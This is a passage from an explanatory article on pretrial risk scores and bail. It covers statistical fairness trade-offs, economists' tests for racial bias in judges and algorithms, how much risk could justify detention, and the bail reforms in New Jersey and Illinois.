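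A vendor also cannot defend every disparity by citing the theorem, because a more accurate score can narrow the gap even if base rates stay the same. If a better forecast raised both *V* and *T* to 90 percent in Groups A and B, the false positive rates would fall to 6.7 and 2.5 percent, and the gap would shrink from about 21 points to 4. No pretrial score comes close to that accuracy. Base rates can change too, since they depend on policing and on the help people get as well as on how they behave.

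Replacing the score with a judge does not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note that their result also applies to human decision-makers, and Chouldechova's identity holds for any way of sorting people into two categories. If judges jailed 500 people in Group A and 250 in Group B, and 60 percent of each would have been arrested if released, the false positive rates would again be 33.3 percent for Group A and 12.5 percent for Group B. But nobody could calculate those rates from the court's records, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have been arrested if released. ProPublica could count COMPAS's false positives because many people with high scores had spent time free.

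## Measuring racial discrimination by judges and by scores

Economists have found ways to estimate whether judges' mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants, even without knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They compare lenient and strict judges who hear similar cases, and have since applied the same approach to algorithms.

### Disparity and discrimination

A racial disparity is a difference in how often two racial groups get a particular decision. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) reports that in New York City between late 2008 and late 2013, 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants were released before trial. Discrimination means treating people of different races differently when they pose the same risk. The gap in release rates does not prove that judges discriminated, because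 the two groups may have differed in how likely they were to miss court or be arrested again.

Researchers often try to separate discrimination from real differences in risk by adjusting for charges and criminal records, but they can adjust for too little or too much. If the data omit a victim's report of threats, a real difference in risk can look like discrimination. Adjusting for the charge can hide discrimination if judges are harsher on drug charges than the risk justifies and Black defendants face more of those charges. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* proposes risk-adjusted regression, which combines all the recorded facts into one estimate of risk and compares people with equal estimates. This avoids adjusting for too much, but facts missing from the data can still bias the comparison.

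### The last person released

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang 2018) looks only at people whom a judge came close to jailing, which avoids having to estimate each person's risk. Suppose a judge ranks defendants by risk and releases the safest first. If the judge applies the same standard to everyone, the last white person and the last Black person released should be equally likely to have a new arrest. If the last white person is more likely to have one, the judge held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

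Comparing the average risk of released defendants can make a judge seem more lenient towards the group they treat more strictly. Suppose a judge accepts a risk of up to 40 percent from white defendants but only 20 percent from Black defendants. The judge releases 100 white people, 80 with a 5 percent risk and 20 with a 40 percent risk, and 100 Black people who all have a 20 percent risk. The average is 12 percent for the white group and 20 percent for the Black group, so the judge seems more lenient towards Black defendants. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, warn about this problem, which also affects comparisons of error rates.

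Court records do not show who was the last person released, but comparing judges who differ in leniency gives a close approximation. In this invented example, each group of judges receives 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants at random.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judges release | 600 | 600 |
| New arrests among them | 90 | 110 |
| Lenient judges release | 700 | 700 |
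| New arrests among them | 114 | 112 |
| New arrests per 100 extra people released | 24 | 2 |

The 100 extra white people the lenient judges released account for 24 new arrests. The 100 extra Black people account for two, so the strict judges were jailing Black people who posed almost no risk.

Arnold and colleagues found a gap about this large in 256,253 cases from Philadelphia and Miami. Among defendants at the margin, the rate of new arrests before the case ended was 23.6 percent for white defendants and 1.4 percent for Black defendants. The two cities contribute very unequally to this result. The estimates below come from Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Online Appendix* (2020), and the ranges are based on their standard errors.

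| Courts | White rate minus Black rate, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 22.2 | 2 to 42 |
| Miami | 26.3 | 4 to 49 |
| Philadelphia | 4.5 | −31 to 40 |

Philadelphia had only seven bail judges, so the result there is compatible with severe bias against either group or with no bias. The evidence comes mostly from Miami, where the study's judges were trial judges who covered weekend bail hearings once or twice a year. Even there, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

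Arnold and colleagues suspect that judges exaggerate a real but small difference in risk. Black defendants were about 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5 percent, and a judge in a hurry might associate Black defendants as a whole with that level of risk. White and Black judges showed similar gaps, which counts against simple hostility as the cause. The gap was larger among less experienced Miami judges, at about 49 points, but the difference from their experienced colleagues could be due to chance.

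The 1.4 percent is oddly low, since the comparable figure among all released Black defendants was about 19 percent. The people whom only lenient judges released were therefore far safer than the people whom nearly every judge released. If judges had ranked Black defendants correctly by risk and only applied a stricter standard to them, the last people released would have been the riskiest of those released. The Miami and Philadelphia judges seem to have ranked Black defendants badly, which is a different fault from holding them to a stricter standard.

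### Bias or another aim

The outcome test can also indicate bias in a judge who treats identical defendants identically. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that this can happen when the judge's risk threshold for detention depends on a factor the researcher cannot observe, even if that factor is equally common in both racial groups.

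Suppose a judge, whatever a defendant's race, releases those whose risk of a new offence is at most 20 percent, or at most 40 percent if they care for small children. Half of the defendants in each racial group are carers. White defendants cluster near 40 percent risk and Black defendants near 20 percent.

| People exactly at the judge's bar | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not carers, 20 percent risk | 10 | 30 |
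| Carers, 40 percent risk | 30 | 10 |
| Average risk | 35% | 25% |

The test would show a 10-point bias against Black defendants, even though race played no part in the judge's decisions. With other numbers, a prejudiced judge could pass the test. Canay and colleagues conclude that the test is valid if the bar varies only by judge and race, which is a strong assumption about how judges think.

Arnold and colleagues accepted that their formal definition had been imprecise and corrected it in 2020. The original compared white and Black defendants who shared all other characteristics, whereas the corrected version compares defendants at the margin, who may also differ in ways other than race.

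Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a more limited reading. A judge who predicts misconduct accurately and applies the same standard to everyone will pass the test, so a judge who fails it must be predicting inaccurately or applying different standards. The cause could be hostility, a false belief about one group, or an aim such as keeping parents at home. Hull calls all of these racial bias, including the treatment of carers in the example.

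That label is too broad for ordinary use, since few people would call a judge racist for sparing parents. But the finding matters even without the label. If the Miami estimate is right, judges there jailed low-risk Black defendants while releasing white defendants who posed much more risk, and the usual legal reasons for detention do not justify that.

### People who would behave alike

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull asked how differently New York judges treat white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. In an invented example, a judge hears the cases of 1,000 white defendants and 1,000 Black defendants.

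| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would have no misconduct | 700 | 600 |
| Released from that group | 560 (80%) | 450 (75%) |
| Would have misconduct | 300 | 400 |
| Released from that group | 180 (60%) | 220 (55%) |
| Released in total | 740 (74%) | 670 (67%) |

The disparity is 7 points. Among people who would behave alike if released, it is 5 points. The other 2 points arise because a larger share of the Black defendants would commit misconduct.

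Court records show how many people the judge released and how many of them engaged in misconduct. They omit the 300 and the 400, which include people in jail. If judges receive cases more or less at random, those numbers should be about the same for every judge in the courthouse, so researchers need only one estimate for each race.

Arnold and colleagues made these estimates by comparing judges' release rates with the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extending the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The disparity was 6.8 points when they compared defendants who came before the same court at the same time.

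| How the researchers extended the trend | Misconduct if all white defendants were released | Misconduct if all Black defendants were released | Gap left among people who would behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Simple curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| More flexible curve | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

Between 62 and 79 percent of the disparity remains. Arnold and colleagues prefer the lowest figure because it is the most cautious. Extending a trend beyond the data is risky, but only a very large error would erase the result. With the white rate at 34.6 percent, the Black rate would have to be 51.6 percent for the remaining gap to disappear.

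By the cautious estimate, 87 percent of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. Newly appointed judges had smaller racial gaps than their colleagues, and the average gap was larger in the second half of judges' cases. This conflicts with the Miami evidence suggesting that experience reduces bias, although the two studies measure different things.

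The New York result compares people who would behave the same way if released, which no judge can know at the hearing, so it does not measure prejudice. A judge who forecasts accurately and applies the same standard to everyone can still jail a larger share of the Black defendants who would have caused no trouble, for the same reason that false positive rates differ when base rates do. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Arnold and colleagues include it deliberately, because American law on "disparate impact" can forbid a practice that harms one racial group without adequate justification, whatever its purpose. In a further analysis that relied on more assumptions, they found signs of both statistical discrimination and racial bias.

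Unequal policing could distort these estimates too. If police are quicker to arrest Black people on release, the data overstate their risk and the studies understate discrimination. For violent crime, the arrest records from 16 states suggest that the data could instead understate their risk, which would lead the studies to overstate discrimination. Reassuringly, Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap in New York when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

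### Scores that leave out race

A score can discriminate by race even if race is not an input. None of the court scores described so far uses race, and supporters sometimes present this as a guarantee of neutrality. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the New York method to a machine learning model they had trained without data on race or ethnicity. The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They estimated that this difference accounted for 77 percent of the total racial gap in the model's recommendations. A simpler regression model, based on a widely used pretrial score, gave a similar result.

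The 8-point gap exceeds both estimates for the city's judges, which suggests that a formula does not necessarily remove discrimination. But the model's designers had not tried to limit the gap. When Kleinberg and colleagues did so in their own New York simulation, they lost little of the reduction in missed court dates.

A model can produce such a gap without any information about race if its inputs differ between groups. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants would all return to court and commit no new offences if released. Police patrolled the Black defendants' neighbourhoods more heavily in the past, so 300 of the Black defendants have an earlier conviction, compared with 200 of the white defendants. A score that recommends release only for people without a conviction would recommend it for 70 percent of the Black defendants and 80 percent of the white defendants.

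Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace algorithmic discrimination to differences of this kind and show how a designer can measure and remove them. The designer must know the race of the people in the data, so a rule against any use of race would also prohibit this method.

Criminal history is the most disputed input. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that a record can reflect biased policing as well as a person's conduct. It cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80 percent of public defenders believed that pretrial tools worsened racial disparities. Public defenders see many bail hearings, but their opinions can't show whether the disparities would have been smaller without the tools.

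Age can have a similar effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants in American data. Being young adds points on the PSA's new-crime scale.

Defenders of using criminal history in risk scores reply that it predicts new arrests. If heavy policing had only inflated Black defendants' records, a given score should overstate their risk, and they should have fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score. In the COMPAS data from Florida, Black defendants instead had slightly higher rates of new arrest in all three risk categories. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is not conclusive, because the same policing could also add to the new arrests that researchers use to test the scores. Checking whether a given record predicts missed court dates equally well for both groups would avoid much of that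 problem.

If courts dropped the score, past policing would still influence bail decisions, because judges read the same criminal record that the score uses. Goh and colleagues found that New York City judges gave earlier convictions and warrants more weight than their power to predict court attendance justified.

New York's Release Assessment also uses convictions and warrants, yet it recommends release at nearly equal rates across racial groups. In violent felony cases from 2021 to 2023, it recommended release on recognizance for 78 percent of Black, 78 percent of Hispanic and 77 percent of white defendants. Goh and colleagues suggest that this may be because it predicts court attendance, while the tools that other researchers have found to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people predict new arrests. Equal recommendation rates do not rule out discrimination, because the groups may differ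 in the share of defendants who would return to court.

### Whether scores change the gap in court

A biased score could narrow racial gaps if the judges who use it would otherwise be more biased, and an unbiased score could widen them if judges follow it selectively. A 2024 systematic review by Lawson and co-authors found little evidence that risk tools had a disparate impact, but few strong studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who draw on that review, conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A tool that changes few orders is unlikely to widen or narrow a racial gap, which may explain why the Dane County trial found no significant effect on racial fairness.

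In New York City, judges' decisions left a wide racial gap in violent felony cases where the risk score recommended release on recognizance.

| Judge's order | Black defendants | Hispanic defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail or remand | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Goh and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white defendants in release on recognizance shrank from 17 points to 9 after they adjusted for other recorded factors. They attribute the change largely to the weight judges put on criminal history and unstable housing. The score had already counted both, so the part of the gap that disappears is not necessarily justified. The remaining 9 points could reflect race itself or facts missing from the data, such as what a victim told the prosecutor.

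If judges had followed every recommendation in these cases, the gap in the table would have disappeared. But some judges may never have read the score, so these figures are not evidence that introducing the score narrowed or widened the gap.

Kentucky is a better test. In Albright's study, the state's recommendation helped white defendants more, mainly because the judges who followed it tended to work in areas where a larger share of defendants were white. This can widen the statewide racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

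Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants with the same score, and judges in both release 20 percent of them without money bail, regardless of race. After the state starts recommending release, the rate rises to 60 percent in the first county and 30 percent in the second.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 80 | 20 | 20% | 60% |
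| Second county | 20 | 80 | 20% | 30% |

Across the two counties, the release rate rises from 20 to 54 percent for white defendants and from 20 to 36 percent for Black defendants, which creates a gap of 18 points. Changing the score's inputs would not close this gap, because everyone in the example has the same score. The state would have to find out why judges in the second county reject the advice more often.

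## How much risk can justify detention

Even if a forecast had no racial bias, a court would still have to decide how high a risk must be before it jails someone. *Salerno* allowed detention for dangerousness without saying how much danger is enough, and the label "high risk" doesn't answer that question. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson 2018) reports the chance of arrest for people given this kind of label by three American tools. People in the top group on the federal courts' tool had a 10 percent chance of any new arrest before trial. On Florida's tool, high-risk people had a 16 percent chance of any new arrest within six months. In Kentucky, people with the PSA's violence flag had an 8.6 percent chance of arrest for a violent crime within six months.

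### A rule for weighing harms

One way to set a threshold is to compare the harm that detention prevents with the harm it does. The argument has four premises.

1. Before a conviction, the state may jail someone for dangerousness only to prevent harm, not because the person deserves it.
2. The expected benefit is the chance of a crime during the period in jail (*p*), times the share of such crimes that jail prevents (*s*), times the harm of the crime (*H*).
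3. The main cost is the harm to the person in jail (*D*), which counts as much as the same harm to anyone else.
4. The state should not cause more harm than it prevents.

It follows that a court should detain someone only if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *D*.

Suppose a court is deciding whether to jail two people for 30 days each. Tom will probably shoplift again, and Uma has a small chance of seriously assaulting someone. The table uses invented numbers and measures harm in days of jail.

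| | Tom, minor theft | Uma, serious assault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crime within 30 days | 60% | 2% |
| Share that jail prevents | 90% | 90% |
| Harm of the crime | Half a day | 30 days |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.27 days | 0.54 days |
| Harm of detention | 30 days | 30 days |

Tom is 30 times as likely to offend as Uma, yet the case for jailing Uma is twice as strong. A score that predicts any new arrest would rate Tom as the higher risk. On these numbers, neither case comes close to justifying detention, but the result for Uma depends on how bad an assault is. If an assault were as bad as five years in jail, detaining her would prevent expected harm equal to about 33 days in jail, and the rule would allow it.

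The rule also has to count crimes that detention causes. Jail can raise the chance of a later arrest, as it did in Philadelphia and Miami. Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup* describes a study of Harris County, Texas, in which misdemeanour defendants held for at least a week had 11 percent more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings than people who had been released. A court should also compare jail with its next best option. If regular check-ins would prevent half of the assaults that jail would prevent, only the other half should count as a benefit of detention.

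### What a month in jail is worth

Economists usually put the harms of detention and crime into dollars. Mayson imagines ten people who each have a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault. By one estimate, the full cost of detaining an average felony defendant until the case ends is $40,300, so detaining all ten would cost $403,000. This would prevent one assault on average, at a cost to society of $119,812 by another estimate. Detention would break even only if each person had about a 34 percent chance of committing an assault.

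That threshold is only as reliable as the cost estimates used to calculate it. Mayson cites estimates of the cost of an assault that range from about $15,000 to $161,000. With the highest estimate, detention would break even at a risk of 25 percent, but with the lowest, it would cost more than it saved even if every person detained was certain to commit an assault. The estimated cost of detention is probably too low, because it is based on what defendants were willing to pay for their freedom, and many had little money.

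Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare the harms of detention and crime directly, without putting a dollar value on either. For example, they asked whether someone would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary, and how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. Respondents had to imagine themselves in both positions. This approach borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

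The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by Mayson and Stevenson in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of the sample had been in jail or prison or had a loved one who had, and that their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. The same was true of respondents with experience of crime.

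Answers varied widely around the medians. The blogger Carter reproduces the spread of answers for assault, which can be used to calculate how likely an assault must be to justify a month in jail. The last column assumes that jail prevents every assault.

| Respondent's place in the ranking | Jail time as bad as an assault | Chance of assault needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | Even certainty is not enough |
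| 25th percentile | 5 days | Even certainty is not enough |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | About 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | About 2.4% |

No risk score identifies a group whose risk is near the median respondent's threshold. In a validation of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, 2.5 percent of the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one such arrest. If each offence was as bad as a serious assault, detention would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented, by the median respondent's valuation.

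Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never justified if the accused person's liberty counts in full. A shorter detention can be easier to justify. They suggest that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50 percent chance of committing a serious assault in those two weeks, because two such detentions would prevent one assault on average, for a total of one month in jail. But they know of no tool that can identify people at that level of risk.

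The 40-to-1 figure is too high if many violent crimes never lead to an arrest. If police made an arrest in only one in five violent crimes, the group's chance of committing one would be closer to 12.5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 8 to 1. That ratio is still far from break-even for the median respondent, though a respondent who thought an assault was as bad as eight months in jail would accept it.

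The survey figures also cover only burglary, robbery and nonsexual assault, so they leave out the crimes judges fear most. Suppose one in 50 of the violent offences in the COMPAS group was a killing, and that a killing is as bad as 30 years in jail. The expected harm prevented by a month's detention would then rise from the equivalent of less than one day in jail to about six days. Someone who considered a killing five times as bad as that would find that detention prevents about as much harm as it causes. The survey is therefore good evidence against jailing people to prevent likely thefts and fights, but weaker evidence against it where there are specific signs that someone may kill.

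### Objections to the price

*Choosing Freedom*, published in Inquest by Mayson, Stevenson and two other researchers, acknowledges that people may be poor at imagining a month in jail or an assault they have never experienced. It also notes that the answers leave out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Stevenson and Mayson expect such harm from both crime and jail, since crime frightens a community and jail takes away parents and workers. They do not expect including it to change the main result, but this is a guess.

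Bambauer and Roth (2021) used the same method to study prison sentences and also found that many people would rather be the victim of a crime than be locked up. In their survey, women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. If groups value liberty differently, a court would have to choose whose answers to use.

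A more basic objection is that the survey asks people to trade off two harms to themselves, while detention protects one person by harming another. Someone may prefer a day in jail to a burglary without thinking that the state may jail an innocent stranger for a day to prevent one. On this view, the state may never lock up a responsible adult for a crime they have not yet committed, even if detention would prevent more harm than it causes. Stevenson and Mayson reply that governments already detain people to prevent harm, as in quarantine and the commitment of people who are dangerous because of mental illness. These examples show that preventive detention is common and often lawful, but an opponent can answer that some of it is wrong too. The civil liberties group NYCLU criticises the Supreme Court's use of such precedents in *Salerno*, including the wartime detention of enemy aliens.

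Other critics think the method gives too much weight to the interests of the accused. If a man has probably beaten his partner, they see no reason to count his month in jail as heavily as her next injury. Stevenson and Mayson find this discount hard to reconcile with the ban on punishment before conviction, but they admit that in some cases it seems unjust not to discount his interests. If his liberty counted half as much, the median respondent's threshold for a month in jail would fall from certainty to 50 percent, which is still 20 times the COMPAS group's rate of violent arrest.

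*Taming Dangerousness* (Baughman, 2024) argues that liberty before trial and public safety do not conflict, because neglecting liberty has led to more crime. That may be true for many people facing minor charges, but it can't be true of everyone, since rearrests within 30 days rose sharply when California suspended bail during the pandemic.

### The equally dangerous stranger

Mayson tests the threshold by asking whether the state could jail someone who poses the same risk as a defendant but is not accused of anything. In her thought experiment, a state's motor vehicle office runs a program that searches visitors' criminal records and picks out those with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Officers then take them to jail. Most people would object, although Florida's tool classified defendants with the same risk as "high risk".

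Mayson concludes that if a 16 percent risk can't justify jailing the visitor, it can't justify jailing the defendant either. She calls this the parity principle, and it applies only to detention meant to prevent crimes unrelated to the case. A court may have special reasons to hold a defendant who would flee or threaten a witness, because those risks arise from the prosecution.

Mayson agrees that a criminal charge is evidence of danger, but the estimate of risk already includes that evidence. Suppose Walt and Xavier both have an 8 percent chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months. Police arrested Walt yesterday, and without the arrest his estimated risk would have been 5 percent. The charge explains why Walt's risk is as high as Xavier's, but not why 8 percent should be enough to jail Walt and not Xavier.

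Defenders of a lower threshold for defendants therefore need to explain why the charge matters apart from raising the estimated risk. One argument is that probable cause to believe Walt committed a crime weakens his claim to be left alone. The law professor Albert Alschuler, whom Mayson discusses, proposed that detention may be justified if a court can conclude from the best available evidence that the defendant has abused his freedom by committing a serious crime.

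Mayson answers that this takes away Walt's liberty because of unproven guilt. Fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. Probable cause is enough for an arrest, but an arrest is meant to let the state bring a case, not to prevent unrelated crimes. She concedes that her answer is open to dispute, because the Supreme Court decisions she relies on concern final findings of guilt rather than short detention before trial. She challenges supporters of this argument to specify which charges would count, how strong the evidence must be, and how much detention each charge would allow.

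Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan also reply that a state that releases a dangerous man from custody is directly responsible for the harm he does. Mayson compares the man to a nurse whom the state has quarantined after exposure to Ebola. If the nurse commits an assault a week after leaving quarantine, few people would blame the state, because it had no right to hold the nurse any longer. The same is true of the defendant unless the state had a right to keep him, which is the point in dispute.

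Jailing someone the police have already arrested is also cheaper than jailing someone who faces no charge, whom they would first have to find and arrest. Mayson puts that extra cost at $900 per person. In her dollar example, it raises the break-even risk only from 33.6 to 34.4 percent, a difference too small for any risk score to detect.

The fear of abuse is a better reason to treat the two groups differently. A government that could jail anyone with a high enough score would have power over the whole population, including its political opponents, and no trial would end the detention. That is a reason to leave Xavier alone, but it doesn't support jailing Walt at a lower level of risk. Mayson's principle allows the state to leave Xavier alone, because it limits the state's authority over defendants without requiring the state to detain everyone else who is equally dangerous.

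Parity alone does not set the threshold. It rules out all detention for dangerousness if the state may never jail people who face no charge, and it could even lower the standard if the public came to accept jailing them easily. Mayson would allow detention only for a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months, but she leaves open whether "substantial" means 5, 30 or 60 percent. She wants legislatures to set a number or, failing that, judges to state their estimate of the person's risk. When she wrote, 19 state constitutions authorised detention for dangerousness, but only six of them required a risk of violence.

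Ball (2020), in *The Peter Parker Problem*, finds the parity argument convincing and uses psychology to explain why people treat the two groups differently. One likely cause is blame, since after a crime reporters can name the judge who released a defendant but not an official who failed to jail a stranger.

### For and against using scores

The dispute about scores is partly about how much risk should justify detention. Someone has to decide where "high risk" begins, and that choice can be hidden in a local table. Judges who work without a score also apply a threshold, though they rarely state it.

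Defenders of scores want judges to have better information than a charge sheet and a few minutes of argument. In a reply to the bail industry published by Law360, supporters pointed out that the most widely used tools are public and that many, including the PSA, do not use postcodes, education or home ownership. They compared scores with money bail, which sorts people by wealth. Scores would be an improvement by that comparison, but it leaves open whether a court should jail everyone with the highest scores.

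Some reformers accept risk scores only under certain conditions. In May 2017, five organisations of defence lawyers and public defenders conditionally endorsed validated tools. By March 2019 the *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* warned that using scores in place of money bail, or alongside it, does not remove existing racial bias from the system. It called for community groups outside the courts to monitor the results. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, similarly call for strong and inclusive governance of the tools and the local tables. Their organisation, Upturn, would use scores only to support release.

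Such a rule follows easily from weighing the harms. A low score can show that detention would prevent too little harm to justify it, whatever the exact value placed on liberty. A high score may mean a 2.5 percent chance of a violent arrest within a month, which is too low to justify detention by most people's values. But the rule works only if judges act on low scores, and in Utah and Kentucky they often did not. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) found it unclear whether the tools typically reduce jailing in a substantial and lasting way.

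Abolitionists want courts to stop using risk scores. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had long supported the scores, took this position on 7 February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) links the change to a year of study and listening, which convinced the institute that pretrial justice requires racial justice. The Appeal's report, *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, quotes the institute as saying the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution". The institute objected to every tool, however old or well tested, because all of them rely on data shaped by unequal policing and courts.

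In November the institute explained its reasons at greater length in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). It argued that the tools rely on biased data, can't accurately predict flight or violent crime, and label people "risky" even when they will probably succeed. The last complaint is accurate for most people with high scores, but it concerns the label and the cut-off. A court could address it by printing "92 percent had no violent arrest" next to the score, though this would not address the complaint about biased data.

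Researchers who work on the tools replied to the institute in an open letter. They later reviewed the evidence on accuracy, racial bias and detention rates, and recommended ways to make the tools support reform. The effect of abolishing the scores depends on what judges would do instead, so neither side can settle the matter by examining the scores alone.

### New Jersey and Illinois

New Jersey uses a risk score, the PSA, and has nearly eliminated cash bail. Its reform took effect on 1 January 2017, after voters amended the state constitution to allow detention without bail. Judges receive the PSA and a recommendation, and a prosecutor who wants someone detained must request a hearing. To order detention, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably assure the person's return to court, protect the public and prevent obstruction of the case.

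Mayson wrote in 2017 that under New Jersey's rule, a recommendation against release could be enough by itself to justify detention. The state's Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *State v. Mercedes* in 2018.

The New Jersey judiciary's report for 2018 compared people released under the old system in 2014 with people released under the new one in 2017.

| Outcome before the case ended | 2014 | 2017 |
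|---|---|---|
| New charge for an indictable crime (roughly a felony) | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| New charge for a lesser offence | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| Attended court | 92.7% | 89.4% |

The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Some of that fall came before the reform, as courts and prosecutors prepared for it. The rise in new charges was small, but comparing two years can't show what caused it. Courts may have released riskier people in 2017, or released similar people sooner, which gave them more time to be charged. The figures are evidence against the prediction of a crime wave, but they don't rule out that the reform did some harm.

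Illinois relies more on the hearing and less on the score. Since 18 September 2023, its judges have not been able to set cash bail for anyone. A judge may detain someone for dangerousness only if the prosecutor files a petition and the charge is on a list in the statute. At the hearing, the prosecutor must prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The proof is evident, or the presumption great, that the person committed the listed offence.
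- The person poses a real and present threat to someone's safety, based on the specific facts of the case.
- No conditions of release can reduce that threat enough.

The first requirement partly meets Mayson's challenge, because detention needs much stronger evidence of guilt than probable cause and is limited to certain charges. Her objection that guilt remains unproved still applies. The second requirement makes it hard to detain someone on a group rate alone. Illinois judges may consult a risk score, but it can't be the only basis for denying release, and the defence can see how it was calculated and challenge it. Like New Jersey, Illinois sets no percentage risk above which jail is justified.

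Statewide crime figures are a poor test of the Illinois law, since crime also fell in much of the rest of the country in 2024. When Cook County judges cut back on cash bail in 2017, the share of released people with a new criminal case did not change. But those judges could still set bail, so the result may not carry over to a complete ban.

Connecticut took a more limited step in 2017, when its legislature restricted cash bail in misdemeanour cases. Judges could still require money if they found that the person was likely to miss court, obstruct justice or endanger someone. Detention can therefore still depend on wealth, which New Jersey and Illinois tried to prevent. If a judge sets bail at $5,000 for each of two equally dangerous men, the one with savings goes home and the other stays in jail, a difference that no threshold of risk can justify.

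### Pressure from Washington and rules in Europe

The federal government has pushed states back towards cash bail. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list states and localities that had largely ended it for crimes that threaten public safety, and told federal agencies to identify funds they could withhold from those places. *Criminal Justice Reform Didn't End — It Decentralized* (Ofer, 2026) describes a sharp punitive turn in federal policy while state governments continued to drive reform. A state could change its decision about cash bail to avoid losing funds, without any new evidence about crime.

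Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI systems to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Some other tools that police use to assess the risk of offending are classed as high-risk under the Act and must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

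The Act doesn't apply to American bail courts, and it is unclear whether its ban would cover the PSA if it did. A score based on age and criminal history looks like profiling, but a judge who also weighs the evidence in the case is not relying solely on the score. Lawyers could also dispute whether a fixed scoring sheet counts as an AI system. The ban would clearly cover Mayson's motor vehicle office example if an AI system chose which visitors to jail based on their profiles alone.
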